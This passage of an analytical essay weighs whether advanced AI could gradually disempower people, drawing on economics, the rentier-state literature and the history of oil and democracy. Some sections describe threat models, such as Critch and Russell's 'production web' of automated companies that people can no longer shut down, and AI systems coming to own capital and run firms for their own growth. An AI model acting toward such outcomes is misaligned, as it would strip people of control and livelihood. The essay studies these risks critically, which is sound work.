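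The counts differ partly because they include different things. The international database that Kulveit and colleagues cite covers the whole economy, including government, where nearly all the recorded income is pay. It also begins in 1950, so it can't show a century of stability by itself. They also cite the economist Nicholas Kaldor, who in 1961 listed steady income shares among the typical facts of economic growth.

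The decline in labor's share of income began long before chatbots, and economists disagree about how much of it comes from automation and how much from foreign competition, the market power of large firms or the way statisticians count. It is therefore weak evidence that machines are making workers unnecessary. It also does little to weaken the argument of *Gradual Disempowerment*, which requires labor's share to be large today but not constant. Even a stable share would be poor evidence about the future. It would fit an elasticity of substitution of 1 between workers and past machines, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI will be different. Calculators took over arithmetic but left people to decide which sums were worth doing, and AI increasingly does both.

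### New work that needs people

A common reply is that new machines have always created work that people do alongside them. An economist writing in Persuasion gives the example of the steam engine. James Watt's engine first replaced an older one that pumped water out of coal mines, and the crews who tended the old engines lost their jobs. Then mines went deeper, textile mills moved away from rivers, and steamships and railroads followed. The mills gave many women their first wages. Western territories that wanted to attract workers and investment expanded married women's rights to own property and make contracts.

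Nobody could have predicted these jobs by looking at the first engine, so being unable to name the jobs of the future isn't evidence that there won't be any. The essay also argues that even if AI, unlike steam, outdoes people at every kind of thinking, people will always want something better than what they have and imagine how to get it, and this will keep them involved in producing it.

That seems right about wanting. But someone who imagines a better kitchen can ask a machine to design and build it. He then takes part as a customer, and customers need money. Andreessen's argument from limitless wants has the same gap.

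A stronger version of the reply comes from trade theory. Ricardo's principle of *comparative advantage* says that two countries gain from trade even if one is better at making everything, because each can concentrate on what it does relatively best. People could trade with AI in the same way. Restrepo accepts that they would keep working, but points out that when one partner is far larger, it makes both goods and sets their prices, so people would work at a wage fixed by the cost of compute. Comparative advantage therefore gives more reason to expect that people would have jobs than that those jobs would be well paid or important.

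Expectations could also work against new jobs. Kulveit and colleagues worry that if people believe a skill will soon be worthless, firms will stop teaching it and students will stop learning it, so machines will be needed sooner. The direction of research matters too. *Persuasion* cites the economist Daron Acemoglu's warning that too much AI development pursues automation for its own sake when it could produce tools that make workers more useful.

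The essay's best present-day example is care for children, old people and the dying, where America is short of workers. If AI handles the paperwork and scheduling, each carer can look after more people, and cheaper care should raise demand for carers. Restrepo suspects that machines could imitate the human touch. He also asks whether parents would keep a sick child from a far better machine doctor because it lacked warmth. Many probably wouldn't, but they might still want a person to sit with the child. Such work could last, and it might be among the best there is for both the carers and the people they look after. But it would give carers little leverage over the rest of the economy, because a carer who stopped work would put pressure on the family that employs her and hardly affect the owners of a data center.

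## Whether an economy needs human buyers and owners

The owners of a data center may have no use for carers, but they seem to need customers. Firms earn money by selling things, households buy most of what they sell, and households without an income can't buy anything. Many people therefore think the fear of disempowerment is mistaken, because owners could not let people become poor without ruining themselves.

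Household spending makes up 70 percent of the American economy, as Kulveit and colleagues note, but this share reflects who has money now and does not show that an economy needs human buyers. American households buy most of the output because most of the income reaches them. Firms also sell to governments, foreigners and other firms, which buy machines and buildings. In China, households have bought about 40 percent of output or less for most of the past twenty years, and the economy has grown much faster than America's, though part of the remaining output went to households abroad.

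Even if the economy as a whole needed human buyers, no single owner would have much reason to keep paying workers so that they can buy things. Suppose a company pays 1,000 workers $50,000 each, and they spend 1 percent of it on the company's own products. If it replaces them all, it saves $50 million a year, less the cost of the machines, and loses $500,000 in sales. Other firms lose the rest of the workers' spending, and they fire people who used to buy from the first company. To prevent this, owners would have to act together or a government would have to intervene.

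### Owners who have all they want

If nobody replaced the workers' spending, output could fall. In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, the economist Alex Imas imagines an island where 100 workers catch fish and pick coconuts for 10 owners. Each owner eats ten of each a day and wants no more. Self-operating nets put the fishermen out of work, but they can still pick coconuts. Then a coconut harvester leaves all the workers without jobs or wages. The machines could supply 10,000 items a day, but the owners want only 200, so most of the machines stand idle.

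Imas turns this into a small model. Output $Y$ depends on how much people buy:

$$Y = \frac{B}{1-m}$$

$B$ is the spending that people do whatever their income, and $m$ is the part of each extra dollar of income that they spend. Suppose workers spend 90 cents of an extra dollar and owners spend 20. If workers receive 60 percent of all income, $m$ averages 62 cents, and with $B = 38$ output is 100. If AI then cuts the workers' share to 5 percent, $m$ falls to 23.5 cents. Goods get much cheaper, but people already have nearly enough of them, so $B$ rises only to about 40. Output falls to about 52, although the economy could produce far more than before.

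In this version, the money that owners don't spend disappears. Imas assumes this to isolate the effect of moving income from workers to owners. In reality, owners invest much of what they save. When he adds investment to the model, firms have to raise it from 15 percent of output to more than half to make up for the lost wages. He thinks that is unrealistic unless many more profitable investments appear.

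Imas himself doubts that output would shrink, because labor's share of income would have to fall extremely far, owners would probably find new things to want, and governments would probably step in first. He suggests a public fund, like Alaska's, that gives everyone a stake in capital.

The argument from demand is strongest if machines can make only things that people consume. A coconut harvester is worthless when nobody buys coconuts. But owners could also build machines that make chips, power stations and more machines, and these products would have buyers as long as someone wanted to expand production.

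### Machines as customers

Economists usually call what people use up consumption and treat it as the purpose of the economy. They call what goes into machines investment, and treat it as a means. Anton Korinek (2018), in *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy*, drops this distinction. In his model, people and machines both absorb goods to maintain, improve and multiply themselves, and both supply work:

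$$X^h + X^m = F(A^h L^h,\ A^m L^m,\ T)$$

The left side is what humans ($h$) and machines ($m$) absorb. The right side is what the economy can make from human work $L^h$, machine work $L^m$, and a resource $T$ in fixed supply, such as land or energy. $A^h$ and $A^m$ measure how productive each kind of work is. The two sides can balance even if humans absorb nothing ($X^h$ is zero), because machines can use everything that machines make. In *Humans, AIAs, and the Return of Malthus*, slides from the same year, Korinek calls it a fallacy that humans are necessary to provide demand. Machines don't need to want anything to absorb resources, and he gives the example of computer viruses, which do so without having a mind.

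This shows that an economy without human buyers is logically consistent, but not that one will develop. It assumes that machines can do all the necessary work, which was the question about production. Korinek doesn't claim that machine demand must hurt people. As long as machines are unproductive, each one takes resources that people could have used. Once they produce more than they absorb, more machines can support more people. The danger comes from $T$, because people and machines would eventually compete for the same land and energy. He suggests regular subsistence payments to humans, or restricted property rights for them, which he calls a human reservation.

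In "Monkey Business", a post on his blog Xenosystems, Land denies that capital exists for human consumption. More generally, he believes that ultimate goals begin as tools. A miser, for example, first wants money for what it buys and ends up just wanting money. That might explain how an economy that started out feeding people could come to do nothing but grow. It doesn't explain why any particular owner would let this happen.

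In *Ascended Economy?* (Slate Star Codex, 2016), Scott Alexander imagines a company that gradually loses its human workers, owners and customers. The company makes batteries for electric cars. Its workers want to support their families, its chief executive wants a yacht, its shareholders want to retire, and a mother who uses one of the cars wants to drive her child to soccer practice. The company replaces its inventor with an algorithm, then its workers with robots, then its chief executive with another algorithm. An automated investment fund buys the shares, and the batteries go into trucks that carry raw materials to other automated companies. Each replacement raises profit, and together they remove everyone in the story who wanted something.

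He gives a simpler example with two companies. One turns steel into mining robots, and the other uses the robots to produce steel. They could trade with each other forever and fill the universe with steel and robots.

Alexander then argues against his own scenario. The first companies sold to people, later ones sold to companies that sold to people, and nobody has a reason to pay for a loop that serves no one. People would also remain the "stockholders of last resort", since every chain of ownership begins with a human investor, though he isn't sure this is right. So he thinks a loop would have to form by accident, or through small errors that add up over a long chain. If each of 100 layers of companies kept 99 percent of what the layer below it was trying to do, only 37 percent would be left. Two pricing programs once drove the price of a book about fly genetics above $20 million without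 anyone intending it. But a loop large enough to run an economy would be a much bigger accident, and Alexander doubts that the future will look like this.

*TASRA* (2023), Critch and Russell's classification of AI risks, describes a production web, a loop of automated companies that trade with one another. The web can form without an accident because automation makes deals faster, so each step toward it is profitable. The companies serve people well at first. By the time people agree that the companies are harming them, the companies' facilities are everywhere and supply people's basic needs, so nobody can switch them off safely. Farmland, drinking water and oxygen run low. In the best case, people manage a shutdown but suffer decades of economic dislocation and perhaps famine. In the worst, they fight the companies, or die out before they can organize.

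In Emerson's terms, people in this story depend on the companies after the companies have stopped depending on them. Critch and Russell therefore want an institution that would watch how automated companies interact and check whether people could still shut them down or redirect them. Competition for speed explains why the companies would trade with one another, but not what would happen to the profits. Shareholders could still ask for dividends and spend them, so the loop shuts people out only if the owners prefer not to spend.

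### Owners who don't spend

Some owners do prefer that, and over time they would come to own nearly everything. Suppose capital yields 30 percent a year and wears out at 5 percent a year. An owner who reinvests a fraction $s$ of the yield increases her capital at the rate

$$g = 0.30\,s - 0.05$$

If an owner reinvests all the yield on her capital, the capital grows 25 percent a year. If she reinvests 30 percent of the yield and spends the other 70 percent, it grows 4 percent a year. In this example, one owner of each kind starts with 100.

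| Year | Saver's capital | Spender's capital | Spender's share of capital | Share of output that anyone consumes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 50% | 35% |
| 10 | 931 | 148 | 14% | 10% |
| 20 | 8,674 | 219 | 2.5% | 1.7% |
| 30 | 80,779 | 324 | 0.4% | 0.3% |

After 20 years the saver is about 40 times richer. The spender spends more than twice as much as she did at the start, but output has grown more than fortyfold, so consumption has dropped from 35 percent of output to less than 2 percent. Firms have still had enough customers, because the saver has bought all the machines. A country that went through this would still be booming, though the 70 percent figure would no longer apply to it.

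The example also weakens one of Alexander's reassurances. He imagines a philanthropist who sets up an automated charity with a fixed aim, such as supporting mathematical research, and argues that it would only be as powerful as its share of the money, perhaps 0.1 percent. But if the charity put off all its spending while everyone else behaved like the spender in the example, it would own half of all capital after about 38 years.

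The growth rates depend on a yield that never falls, which is plausible only if machines can replace workers well enough for production to continue without them. While people are still necessary, extra machines are worth less and less because nobody is free to use them, and the saver's capital would stop growing once the yield fell to 5 percent. Even if machines wore out at 30 percent a year, the gap between the saver and the spender would widen, because the saver's capital would stay constant while the spender's shrank by 21 percent a year.

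People must spend some of their income to live, but someone with $10 billion earning 30 percent a year could live in luxury on 1 percent of that income and reinvest the rest. The winners could therefore be a few very rich families, trusts that never pay out much, or companies that AI systems run for their own growth. Whether owning capital could protect people who have lost their jobs depends largely on which of these the winners are.

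### Living on capital

In the hopeful version, machines do the work and people live on the income from owning them. Beren Millidge (2024), in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, compares these owners to the feudal aristocracy, which controlled politics and owned nearly all the capital, which was then land. The aristocrats seemed well placed to profit from the industrial revolution because it needed huge investments, but within one or two centuries they had become minor players, in some countries without any violence.

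Landlords lost their position to industrialists, and Millidge thinks the owners of today's capital would lose theirs to AI systems for similar reasons. A medieval landlord knew what each field yielded and could take almost all the surplus as rent, but his successor couldn't tell what a factory site was worth, and the industrialist could. The new fortunes came from factories and railways, and owning land was little help in judging which of them would be profitable. Investors can't get around this problem by buying a little of everything, because the fastest growth happens in new companies that outsiders find hard to invest in.

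So some of the new wealth always goes to newcomers, and even if the amount is small, incumbents eventually own almost none of the economy. If they keep 99 percent of the gains in each round of growth, their share halves in about 69 rounds. Millidge believes they keep less than half, and at one half their share would fall below 1 percent after seven rounds. Faster growth makes the rounds shorter. He doesn't think people would be poor, though. Like the descendants of many aristocrats, they might live much better than their ancestors did but matter much less.

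The analogy is imperfect because the industrialists who displaced the landlords were people, and the law let them keep what they earned. AI systems can't legally own anything today. The law would have to change for wealth to pass to them, and some people want it to. *Consider granting AIs freedom* describes a proposal to let AI agents own themselves and enter into contracts. Millidge, who opposes creating independent AI agents, says there is little direct economic incentive to build them.

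His last argument applies even if the law stays the same. Shareholders already have little control over the companies they own, because managers know and care more about any one company than shareholders do. If AI systems ran the companies, people could keep their shares and legal rights and still have very little influence over what the companies did.

When Millidge reposted the essay on LessWrong as *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment*, readers disputed both its history and its conclusion. One objected that the heirs of European nobles are still very rich on average. Others replied that this counts only the survivors, and pointed to the French royal family and the Qing dynasty. Another reader made a better objection, that if AI systems reliably did what their owners wanted, owners would have no managers to distrust and would know as much as any rival. It would be as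 if, during the industrial revolution, some of the industrialists and workers had devoted themselves to enriching the aristocrats, in proportion to the aristocrats' share of the capital.

That seems right, and it means that aligning individual AI systems would help owners of capital more than *Gradual Disempowerment* suggests, but would do nothing for people who own none.

### If the law holds

In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, published in late 2025, the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel assume that property rights survive but still worry that wealth will concentrate. They revisit the French economist Thomas Piketty's argument that it does so indefinitely unless wars, spendthrift heirs or taxes interrupt it. They think he was wrong about the past. If a few people own all the oases in a desert and keep digging new ones, water becomes so cheap that the owners' combined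 income falls and everyone who drinks it benefits. Capital has worked the same way because it needed workers, so accumulating more of it lowered its yield and raised wages. Once machines can replace workers, accumulating capital no longer has these effects.

The Gini coefficient measures inequality and is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before taxes and benefits and 0.75 for wealth. If all income came from capital, and everyone's capital were equally productive, the income figure would rise to about 0.75. The highest income figure on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

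But people don't own the same kinds of capital. About half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans is housing, and a house contributes nothing to making robots. The richest 1 percent of households own 54 percent of publicly traded shares, and the poorer half own 1 percent. The companies likely to grow fastest are often private, so most people can't buy into them. Even if everybody saved at the same rate and earned the same return, Trammell and Patel think the figure for incomes could settle at about 0.95. It would go higher if the rich continued to save more and earn higher returns, as they do now.

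They conclude that nearly everything would eventually belong to those who were richest when full automation arrived, saved the most and could best bind their heirs to do the same. This is the human version of the saver in the example above. They also expect charitable foundations to gain. American law generally requires foundations to spend 5 percent of their assets a year, but at a yield of 30 percent and wear of 5 percent, a foundation would still grow by 20 percent a year.

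A commenter writing as a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment* replied to Trammell and Patel, citing Millidge, that AI systems would end up owning the capital. The human share would then fall to roughly zero, and today's rich families would lose out along with everyone else. Both sides expect ownership to flow to whoever is most patient and best informed, but they disagree about whether that will be a person. On either view, most people lose their share of the economy.

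People could still live well without wages. L Rudolf L's best case, which Alexander quotes in *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, is a richer, more unequal and very static Norway, where the benefits of AI reach everyone as oil money does now. But Norwegians get that money because their state collects it. An American who rents his home and owns no shares has no capital to live on, so ownership could replace his wages only if somebody gave him capital.

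Trammell and Patel would do this by taxing capital, at higher rates for larger fortunes, and by topping up small inheritances. They think automation makes this easier in one way, because governments would no longer have to let people keep most of what they earn to get them to work hard. But they worry that capital can leave. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries, and one raises its tax, so she puts all her new investment in the other. At a return of 5 percent a year, it takes around a decade before she has twice as much capital in the lower-tax country as in the higher-tax one. At 100 percent, it takes a year. Robot factories would also no longer have to be near skilled workers, so they could go almost anywhere, perhaps even into international waters or space. Trammell and Patel therefore think the tax would need nearly worldwide agreement, but a country that refused to join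 might attract so much capital that it outgrew all the others combined.

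## Whether states serve people because they tax them

A government that lowers taxes on robot factories to keep them from moving abroad is bargaining with owners who can take their money elsewhere. Some historians and political scientists think parliaments began through similar bargains. If they are right, people gained part of their influence over the state because it wanted their taxes, and they could lose that part if the state came to depend on the profits of machines instead.

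### What taxpayers got for their money

Charles Tilly argues in *Coercion, Capital, and European States* (1990) that kings needed more money to fight one another than their own lands brought in, and had to raise it from subjects who could hide goods, send money abroad or refuse to pay. Where trade was rich, rulers often found it cheaper to negotiate with merchants and cities than to send soldiers, and in return the merchants got assemblies, courts and protection for their property. In Russia, where there was less trade to tax, the tsars relied on landlords and force to get money from the peasants.

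The tsars needed their peasants at least as much as Dutch rulers needed their merchants. But merchants could move their money, while the law tied serfs to the land. So a state's need for taxes gives it a reason to serve people only if they can withhold the revenue.

Margaret Levi's *Of Rule and Revenue* (1988) explains why such bargains can last. She assumes that rulers want as much revenue as they can get. Inspecting everyone and punishing cheats costs money, so taxes are cheap to collect only if most people pay without a visit from a collector. They do this partly because the state could punish them, and partly because they think they get something in return and that their neighbors are paying too. A government that breaks its promises has to spend more on collection and raises less.

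In a made-up kingdom, the king collects 30,000 crowns a year without the merchants' consent, after paying his collectors. If he grants the merchants an assembly with a say over spending, they stop hiding their goods and he collects 85,000. The assembly then spends a fifth of his revenue on things he doesn't want, which leaves him 68,000. He grants the assembly because the bargain leaves him 38,000 crowns better off.

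The theory explains parliaments better than it explains votes for everyone. In eighteenth-century Britain, poor households paid taxes on beer, salt and soap, and almost none of them could vote. Brewers handed over the tax and added it to the price, so a laborer could withhold it only by going without beer. The theory may also fit other regions less well. Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, quotes the political scientist John Waterbury, who found little evidence that taxes in the Middle East had ever led people to demand that rulers account for how they spent the money. Harsh taxes there caused revolts, but not pressure for democracy.

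### A king who finds oil

If rulers share power because they need taxes, a ruler with another source of money has less reason to share it. In 1970, Hossein Mahdavy, writing about Iran, used the term *rentier state* for a country whose government receives substantial rents from foreigners. A rent is income from owning something scarce, beyond what it costs to produce. Hazem Beblawi and Giacomo Luciani developed the idea in *The Rentier State* (1987). Beblawi added the conditions that the money goes straight to the government and that only a few people are involved in earning it. Oil fits this description well, but most farming doesn't, because farming needs many workers and the money goes to farmers.

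If the king in the example strikes oil, the merchants can hide their goods as well as before, and their consent still brings in an extra 55,000 crowns. But an assembly would now have a say over the oil money too.

| Oil income | King's money without an assembly | King's money with an assembly |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | 68,000 |
| 100,000 | 130,000 | 148,000 |
| 190,000 | 220,000 | 220,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,030,000 | 868,000 |

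If the king collects $T_0$ without consent and $T_a$ with it, and an assembly would cost him a fraction $c$ of all his revenue, he gains from granting one only while oil income stays below

$$R^{*} = \frac{(1-c)\,T_a - T_0}{c}$$

With these numbers $R^{*}$ is 190,000. Above that, he does better alone. If he has a million crowns, he might even stop taxing the merchants, since collecting their 30,000 would hardly be worth the trouble.

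The example also suggests why it matters when the oil is discovered. A king who has no assembly can decline to create one, but if an assembly already controls the treasury, he would have to overthrow it to get the money for himself.

Low taxes are only one way oil might keep people quiet. Ross distinguishes them from spending oil money to buy support and from keeping businesses and civic groups dependent on the state. He also considers two explanations that don't depend on taxation. Oil can pay for soldiers and police, and an oil economy may grow rich without the schooling and skilled jobs that elsewhere prepare people to organize.

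### The intelligence curse

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) applies this theory to AI. Rudolf Laine blogs as L Rudolf L. David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors on *Gradual Disempowerment*, reviewed drafts of the series, so its agreement with that paper isn't independent support.

*The Intelligence Curse* argues that powerful people and organizations look after ordinary people either because they get taxes or profits in return or because ordinary people can threaten their power. A government that taxes wages gains when its citizens earn more, so it builds schools, roads and courts. The paper argues that AGI will be more like oil than like the steam engine, because it will take enormous capital to develop and a few laboratories, governments and makers of chips and robots will control it. Once the government's revenue comes from them, it earns nothing extra by educating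 anyone, so it would have no financial reason to pay for schools, even if parents might still prefer human teachers.

They suggest watching where governments get their money. In 2022, taxes on companies made up 11.5 percent of revenue in the average member of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries. Oil supplies about 30 percent of state revenue in Norway and 75 percent in Saudi Arabia, and mining supplies about a third in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. When other countries' budgets look more like these, they write, the curse is taking hold. But Norway and the Congo have similar shares, and life in the two countries is very different, so the measure can't be much of a warning by itself.

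The Congo is also a weak example. Drago and Laine ask how a country with $24 trillion of untapped minerals can be so poor, but minerals still in the ground bring in no revenue, so they can't have freed the government from taxing its people. The World Bank, which they quote, attributes the country's poverty to a long history of conflict and instability. Woodhouse's *You Will Eat The Bugs*, a popular retelling of their argument, leaves out the war and describes a government that is rich from mining and has no reason to serve anyone.

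Drago and Laine expect AI to be worse than oil. Oil states still need people to run the wells, the army and the ministries. Their oil will also run out, which gives their rulers a reason to develop other industries. Drago and Laine point out that Saudi Arabia began to reform its treatment of women while it was trying to diversify its economy. That fits the dependence premise, though the young crown prince also wanted support at home and approval abroad.

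*Gradual Disempowerment* uses the oil case more cautiously, as an illustration. In it, Kulveit and colleagues also give an opposite example, South Korea and Taiwan, whose authoritarian governments had to invest in schooling and the rule of law. They consider this a substantial reason why both became democracies about two generations later. They forecast that a state that gets its revenue from AI may well keep holding elections, but would lose less by rolling back civil liberties. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) describes a scenario in which AGI concentrates the world economy and breaks democratic institutions. He calls this a tail risk, an unlikely outcome with severe effects, whereas Drago and Laine call the outcome they describe the default.

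### What the comparison needs

An AI economy would have to resemble an oil economy in several ways for the lesson to carry over.

- The buyers have to be somebody other than the country's own people. Kuwait's customers are abroad, so Kuwaitis could all be penniless and the oil would still sell. An AI company needs people at home to have money only for as long as they are its main customers.
- A few owners have to control the income. If dozens of companies offered equally good AI, competition would push the price down toward the cost of chips and electricity, and there would be little rent for a government to live on.
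- The government has to get the money. An oil state usually owns the oil, but private companies own the leading AI systems, so a government would have to tax them. They could lobby, or threaten to leave. By Tilly's logic it would then bargain with them, much as kings did with merchants.
- The country has to lack institutions strong enough to control the money when it arrives.

Drago and Laine accept most of this. They expect a government to cater to the AI companies that fund it, and they see strong institutions and an economy that still needs people as the two main ways to escape the curse.

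The comparison with oil states applies less to countries that have no AI companies. Oil makes the state that owns it rich, but most states would be buying AI from elsewhere. If a French accountant lost her job to software from California, France would lose the tax on her wages, and much of the profit would go to a company it might struggle to tax. Kuwait's government doesn't depend on its citizens' taxes, but France's would be short of money and might depend more than before on anyone who still had some.

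### What oil did to democracy

For a long time the evidence came mostly from case studies of the Middle East, where nearly every oil-rich government had been authoritarian since independence, so there were few democratic ones to compare them with. Ross used figures on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997 to test whether those that exported more oil, relative to the size of their economies, were less democratic five years later. After allowing for income, religion, OECD membership and how democratic the countries had been to start with, he estimated that relying on oil as heavily as Kuwait or Nigeria lowered a country's democracy score by about 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 10.

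The damage was greater in poor countries. He estimated that oil exports of $10 billion a year would lower the score of a country of 20 million people by 0.93 points if income per person was $800 a year, but by only 0.16 if it was $8,000.

Ross mostly compared different countries, though, and oil states differ from others in many ways. In a footnote he reports that when he compared each country only with itself over time, the effect of oil was no longer statistically significant. When he allowed separately for the seven countries of the Arabian Peninsula, the effect shrank by about 60 percent.

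A country may rely on oil because it never developed much else, and whatever held back its other industries may have held back democracy too. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, Haber and Menaldo (2011) therefore compared countries with their own past, using data reaching back to 1800. Of 53 countries that relied on oil or minerals, eight seemed to become less democratic as income from these resources grew, 19 seemed to become more democratic, and 26 showed no clear pattern. They concluded that there was no resource curse.

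Using the same data, Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, found that dictatorships with and without oil became democracies at almost the same rate between 1940 and 1980, but that those without oil did so more than twice as often after 1980. To explain the change, they point out that no country produced as much as $100 of oil per person before 1918, and only four did in 1949. Foreign companies kept much of the profit until the 1970s, when governments across the developing world seized the companies' assets or forced better terms on them. By one estimate, the governments' share of the profits rose from 50 percent in the early 1960s to 98 percent by 1974.

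This also explains how Haber and Menaldo could find no harm from oil. Oil states became somewhat more democratic after the 1970s, but other countries moved much further, and comparing each country only with its own past misses that gap.

Andersen and Ross are more convincing about the direction of the effect than about its size. If oil began to matter in 1980, an extra $2,600 or so of oil income per person lowered a country's score by about one point out of 100 over five years. If it began in 1984, the drop was 4.7 points. They concede that they can't prove the nationalizations caused the change. If the nationalizations did cause it, the history fits poorly with a simple version of the intelligence curse, because oil did little harm to democracy while private companies kept the money. Companies that keep their AI profits may corrupt or overpower a government, but they don't give its leaders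 a large income to rule with.

Others have looked for events that governments don't control. Tsui (2011), in *More Oil, Less Democracy*, studied the timing and size of oil discoveries and found that discovering 100 billion barrels, roughly what Iraq started with, left a country's level of democracy almost 20 percentage points below its earlier trend after 30 years. The effect was larger where the oil was better and cheaper to extract, as one would expect if oil profits reduce democracy.

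If oil helps dictatorships survive, running out of it should weaken them. *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* (Andersen, Hamang and Ross, 2022) tested this on 36 countries whose production had peaked and then fallen for at least ten years. Ten years after the peak, 33 of them were more democratic. Much of the world became more democratic in the same decades, so that number alone is weak evidence. After allowing for the general trend among these oil producers, their democracy scores were about 9 percentage points higher 15 years after the peak, and about 13 points higher in countries that peaked after 1980. The oil producers remained much less democratic than countries without oil, and those that peaked after 1980 had been falling further behind until their production peaked.

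Ross (2013) reviews the literature in *The Politics of the Resource Curse* and concludes that there is robust evidence that petroleum makes authoritarian governments last longer. He co-wrote much of that evidence, but the discovery and depletion studies use different methods and point the same way, so he seems more likely than not to be right.

According to Andersen and Ross, other studies show that oil keeps dictatorships from becoming democracies but has no average effect on countries that are already democratic. Drago and Laine cite a similar result, that fairly democratic countries escaped the harm when they found oil. So the oil record gives people in dictatorships more reason to worry about AI revenue than people in democracies, because oil has rarely ended democracy where it already existed.

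### Was it the taxes?

Even where oil does keep dictators in power, missing taxes may not be the main reason. Ross tested this by adding to his model the share of government revenue that came from taxes on income, profits, goods and services. Governments that relied more on these taxes were more democratic, as the theory implies, but accounting for this reduced the estimated effect of oil on democracy by only 17 percent. The link between taxes and democracy also faded when he looked two or three years after a change in taxes. It ought to last longer if taxation slowly builds a habit of holding the government to account.

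His measure also combines taxes on company profits with taxes on people. A government funded entirely by taxes on AI companies would score as high as one funded by income tax, although Drago and Laine think the two would behave in opposite ways. So his result can't show which kind of tax matters.

Tsui found that his estimates became less precise when he divided the oil by the number of people. If oil worked mainly by sparing citizens from taxes, the amount per person should matter most, since it determines how much tax each person avoids. The total makes more sense as a measure of how much rulers gain by staying in power. In the 27 countries with data in the depletion study, government revenue was down by about 10 percent of national output ten years after the peak, while protests for democracy rose and elections became more competitive. That could be because rulers had less money to spend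 on preventing unrest, or because they began taxing people who then wanted a say in government.

The difference affects which remedy would work best. If a government paid all its AI revenue to citizens and then taxed some of it back to make them taxpayers again, they would have no more to withhold than before, because the government could keep the money in the first place. If the danger is a huge budget under a ruler's personal control, it would help more to put the money out of his reach before he wants it.

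### Provision and power

Drago and Laine quote the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who describe a disagreement among theorists about whether a ruler with oil will neglect his people or spoil them. Beblawi and Luciani expected rulers to buy off the population with generous welfare. Others, including Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, expected a small elite to keep the money, because the elite doesn't need a healthy or educated population to get rich.

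States with large incomes from natural resources have served their people in some cases and neglected them in others. Between 1995 and 2014, Oman and Equatorial Guinea each had slightly more than $8,000 a year per person in income from natural resources, and a single autocrat had ruled each country since the 1970s. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 deaths per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality was still 109 per thousand in 2010, and most people lived in abject poverty while the president's circle kept the money.

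Oman is a serious problem for the claim that governments provide for people only because they need their taxes. The sultan didn't need taxes, but he provided clinics anyway. Eibl and Hertog think he and the other Gulf monarchs spent money on their people because they feared revolt, which would mean they still needed their people to stay quiet. Drago and Laine reply that a ruler who pays for calm can go back to repression, and that AI may make repression cheaper. That is possible, but by 2010 the sultan could have done so for nearly 40 years, and Oman still had its clinics.

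Omanis elect an advisory council, but they can't vote the sultan out. Kuwait's elected parliament had real powers, including the power to question ministers, until the emir suspended it in 2024. Saudi Arabia has no elected national legislature. The lowest democracy score in the depletion study, 0.013 on a scale from 0 to 1, is Saudi Arabia's for 1975 to 1978, when oil money was pouring in. These governments have given their citizens a great deal, but citizens who want something else have no reliable way to make their government provide it.

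So the Gulf looks much like relative disempowerment. A poor family in Equatorial Guinea would be far better off living this way, which critics of the Gulf sometimes forget. But so much depends on the ruler. Omanis could not have chosen Qaboos over someone like Equatorial Guinea's president, Teodoro Obiang, and nothing in their position would have protected them from a ruler like him.

Norwegians have both oil wealth and the vote. Their country's oil fund is worth more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per person. If the government spends 3 percent of it a year, that comes to roughly $9,000 each, which helps a lot but is not enough to live on. The economist Steinar Holden, a former adviser to the finance ministry whom Drago and Laine quote, attributes Norway's combination of wealth and democracy to conditions that existed before the oil. Norway had been a stable democracy since 1905, with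 honest officials, working courts and newspapers that monitored the government. Norwegians already had a parliament when the oil money came, so no ruler could refuse them one.

Botswana is in some ways a harder test. It tops Ross's list of countries that rely on non-fuel minerals, and its exports of them, mostly diamonds, are worth 35 percent of its economy. It was poor at independence in 1966 and has held regular elections since. One party won all of them until 2024, when voters removed it during a slump in diamond sales. The party left office when it lost, though a skeptic could read its 58 years in power as a mild case of the resource curse.

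Neither country has gone as far as the AI forecasts predict. About 70 percent of Norway's state revenue comes from sources other than oil, mostly taxes on work, spending and ordinary businesses, so its politicians still have to care whether Norwegians are healthy, skilled and willing to pay taxes. Nobody knows how long voters would keep control of a government that got almost nothing from them.

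## Whether states serve people because they need soldiers and officials

Even a ruler who doesn't need to tax people may need them to fight, keep order and run government offices. Norway has oil revenue but still needs soldiers, so it drafts young men and, since 2015, young women.

A state's need for soldiers and officials could protect people in two ways. A government that fights with a mass army has to recruit a large part of the population, and may have to offer votes or benefits in return. Every government also relies on soldiers, police and officials who can refuse to carry out its orders. A country that replaces its conscripts with a small professional army no longer has to win over the whole population, but its generals still need the professionals to obey.

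### The era of the mass army

The idea that those who fight get a share of power is old. Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage (2012), in *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army*, trace it to "The Constitution of the Athenians", a text probably from the fifth century BC. Its unknown author disliked democracy but conceded that poor Athenians had earned their privileges because they rowed the warships.

The sociologist Stanislav Andreski turned the idea into a general theory in *Military Organization and Society* (1954). He called the share of the population that a state uses for war its *military participation ratio*. When the ratio is high, he argued, social inequality falls because rulers need the goodwill of large numbers of armed men. When a few specialists do the fighting, as armored knights did, they can live off everybody else.

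Onorato and colleagues measured a ratio very close to this one for 13 great powers between 1600 and 2000. These are their averages for years when a great power was at war.

| Century | Average size of the army | Average share of the population |
|---|---|---|
| 17th | 95,000 | 1.8% |
| 18th | 180,000 | 1.6% |
| 19th | 482,000 | 1.7% |
| 20th | 2,763,000 | 3.4% |

Armies grew fivefold between the seventeenth and nineteenth centuries, but the population grew roughly as much, so the share of people in the army hardly changed. The two world wars account for most of the later jump in that share. The highest share before the twentieth century was Sweden's 19 percent in 1632, which includes many hired foreigners.

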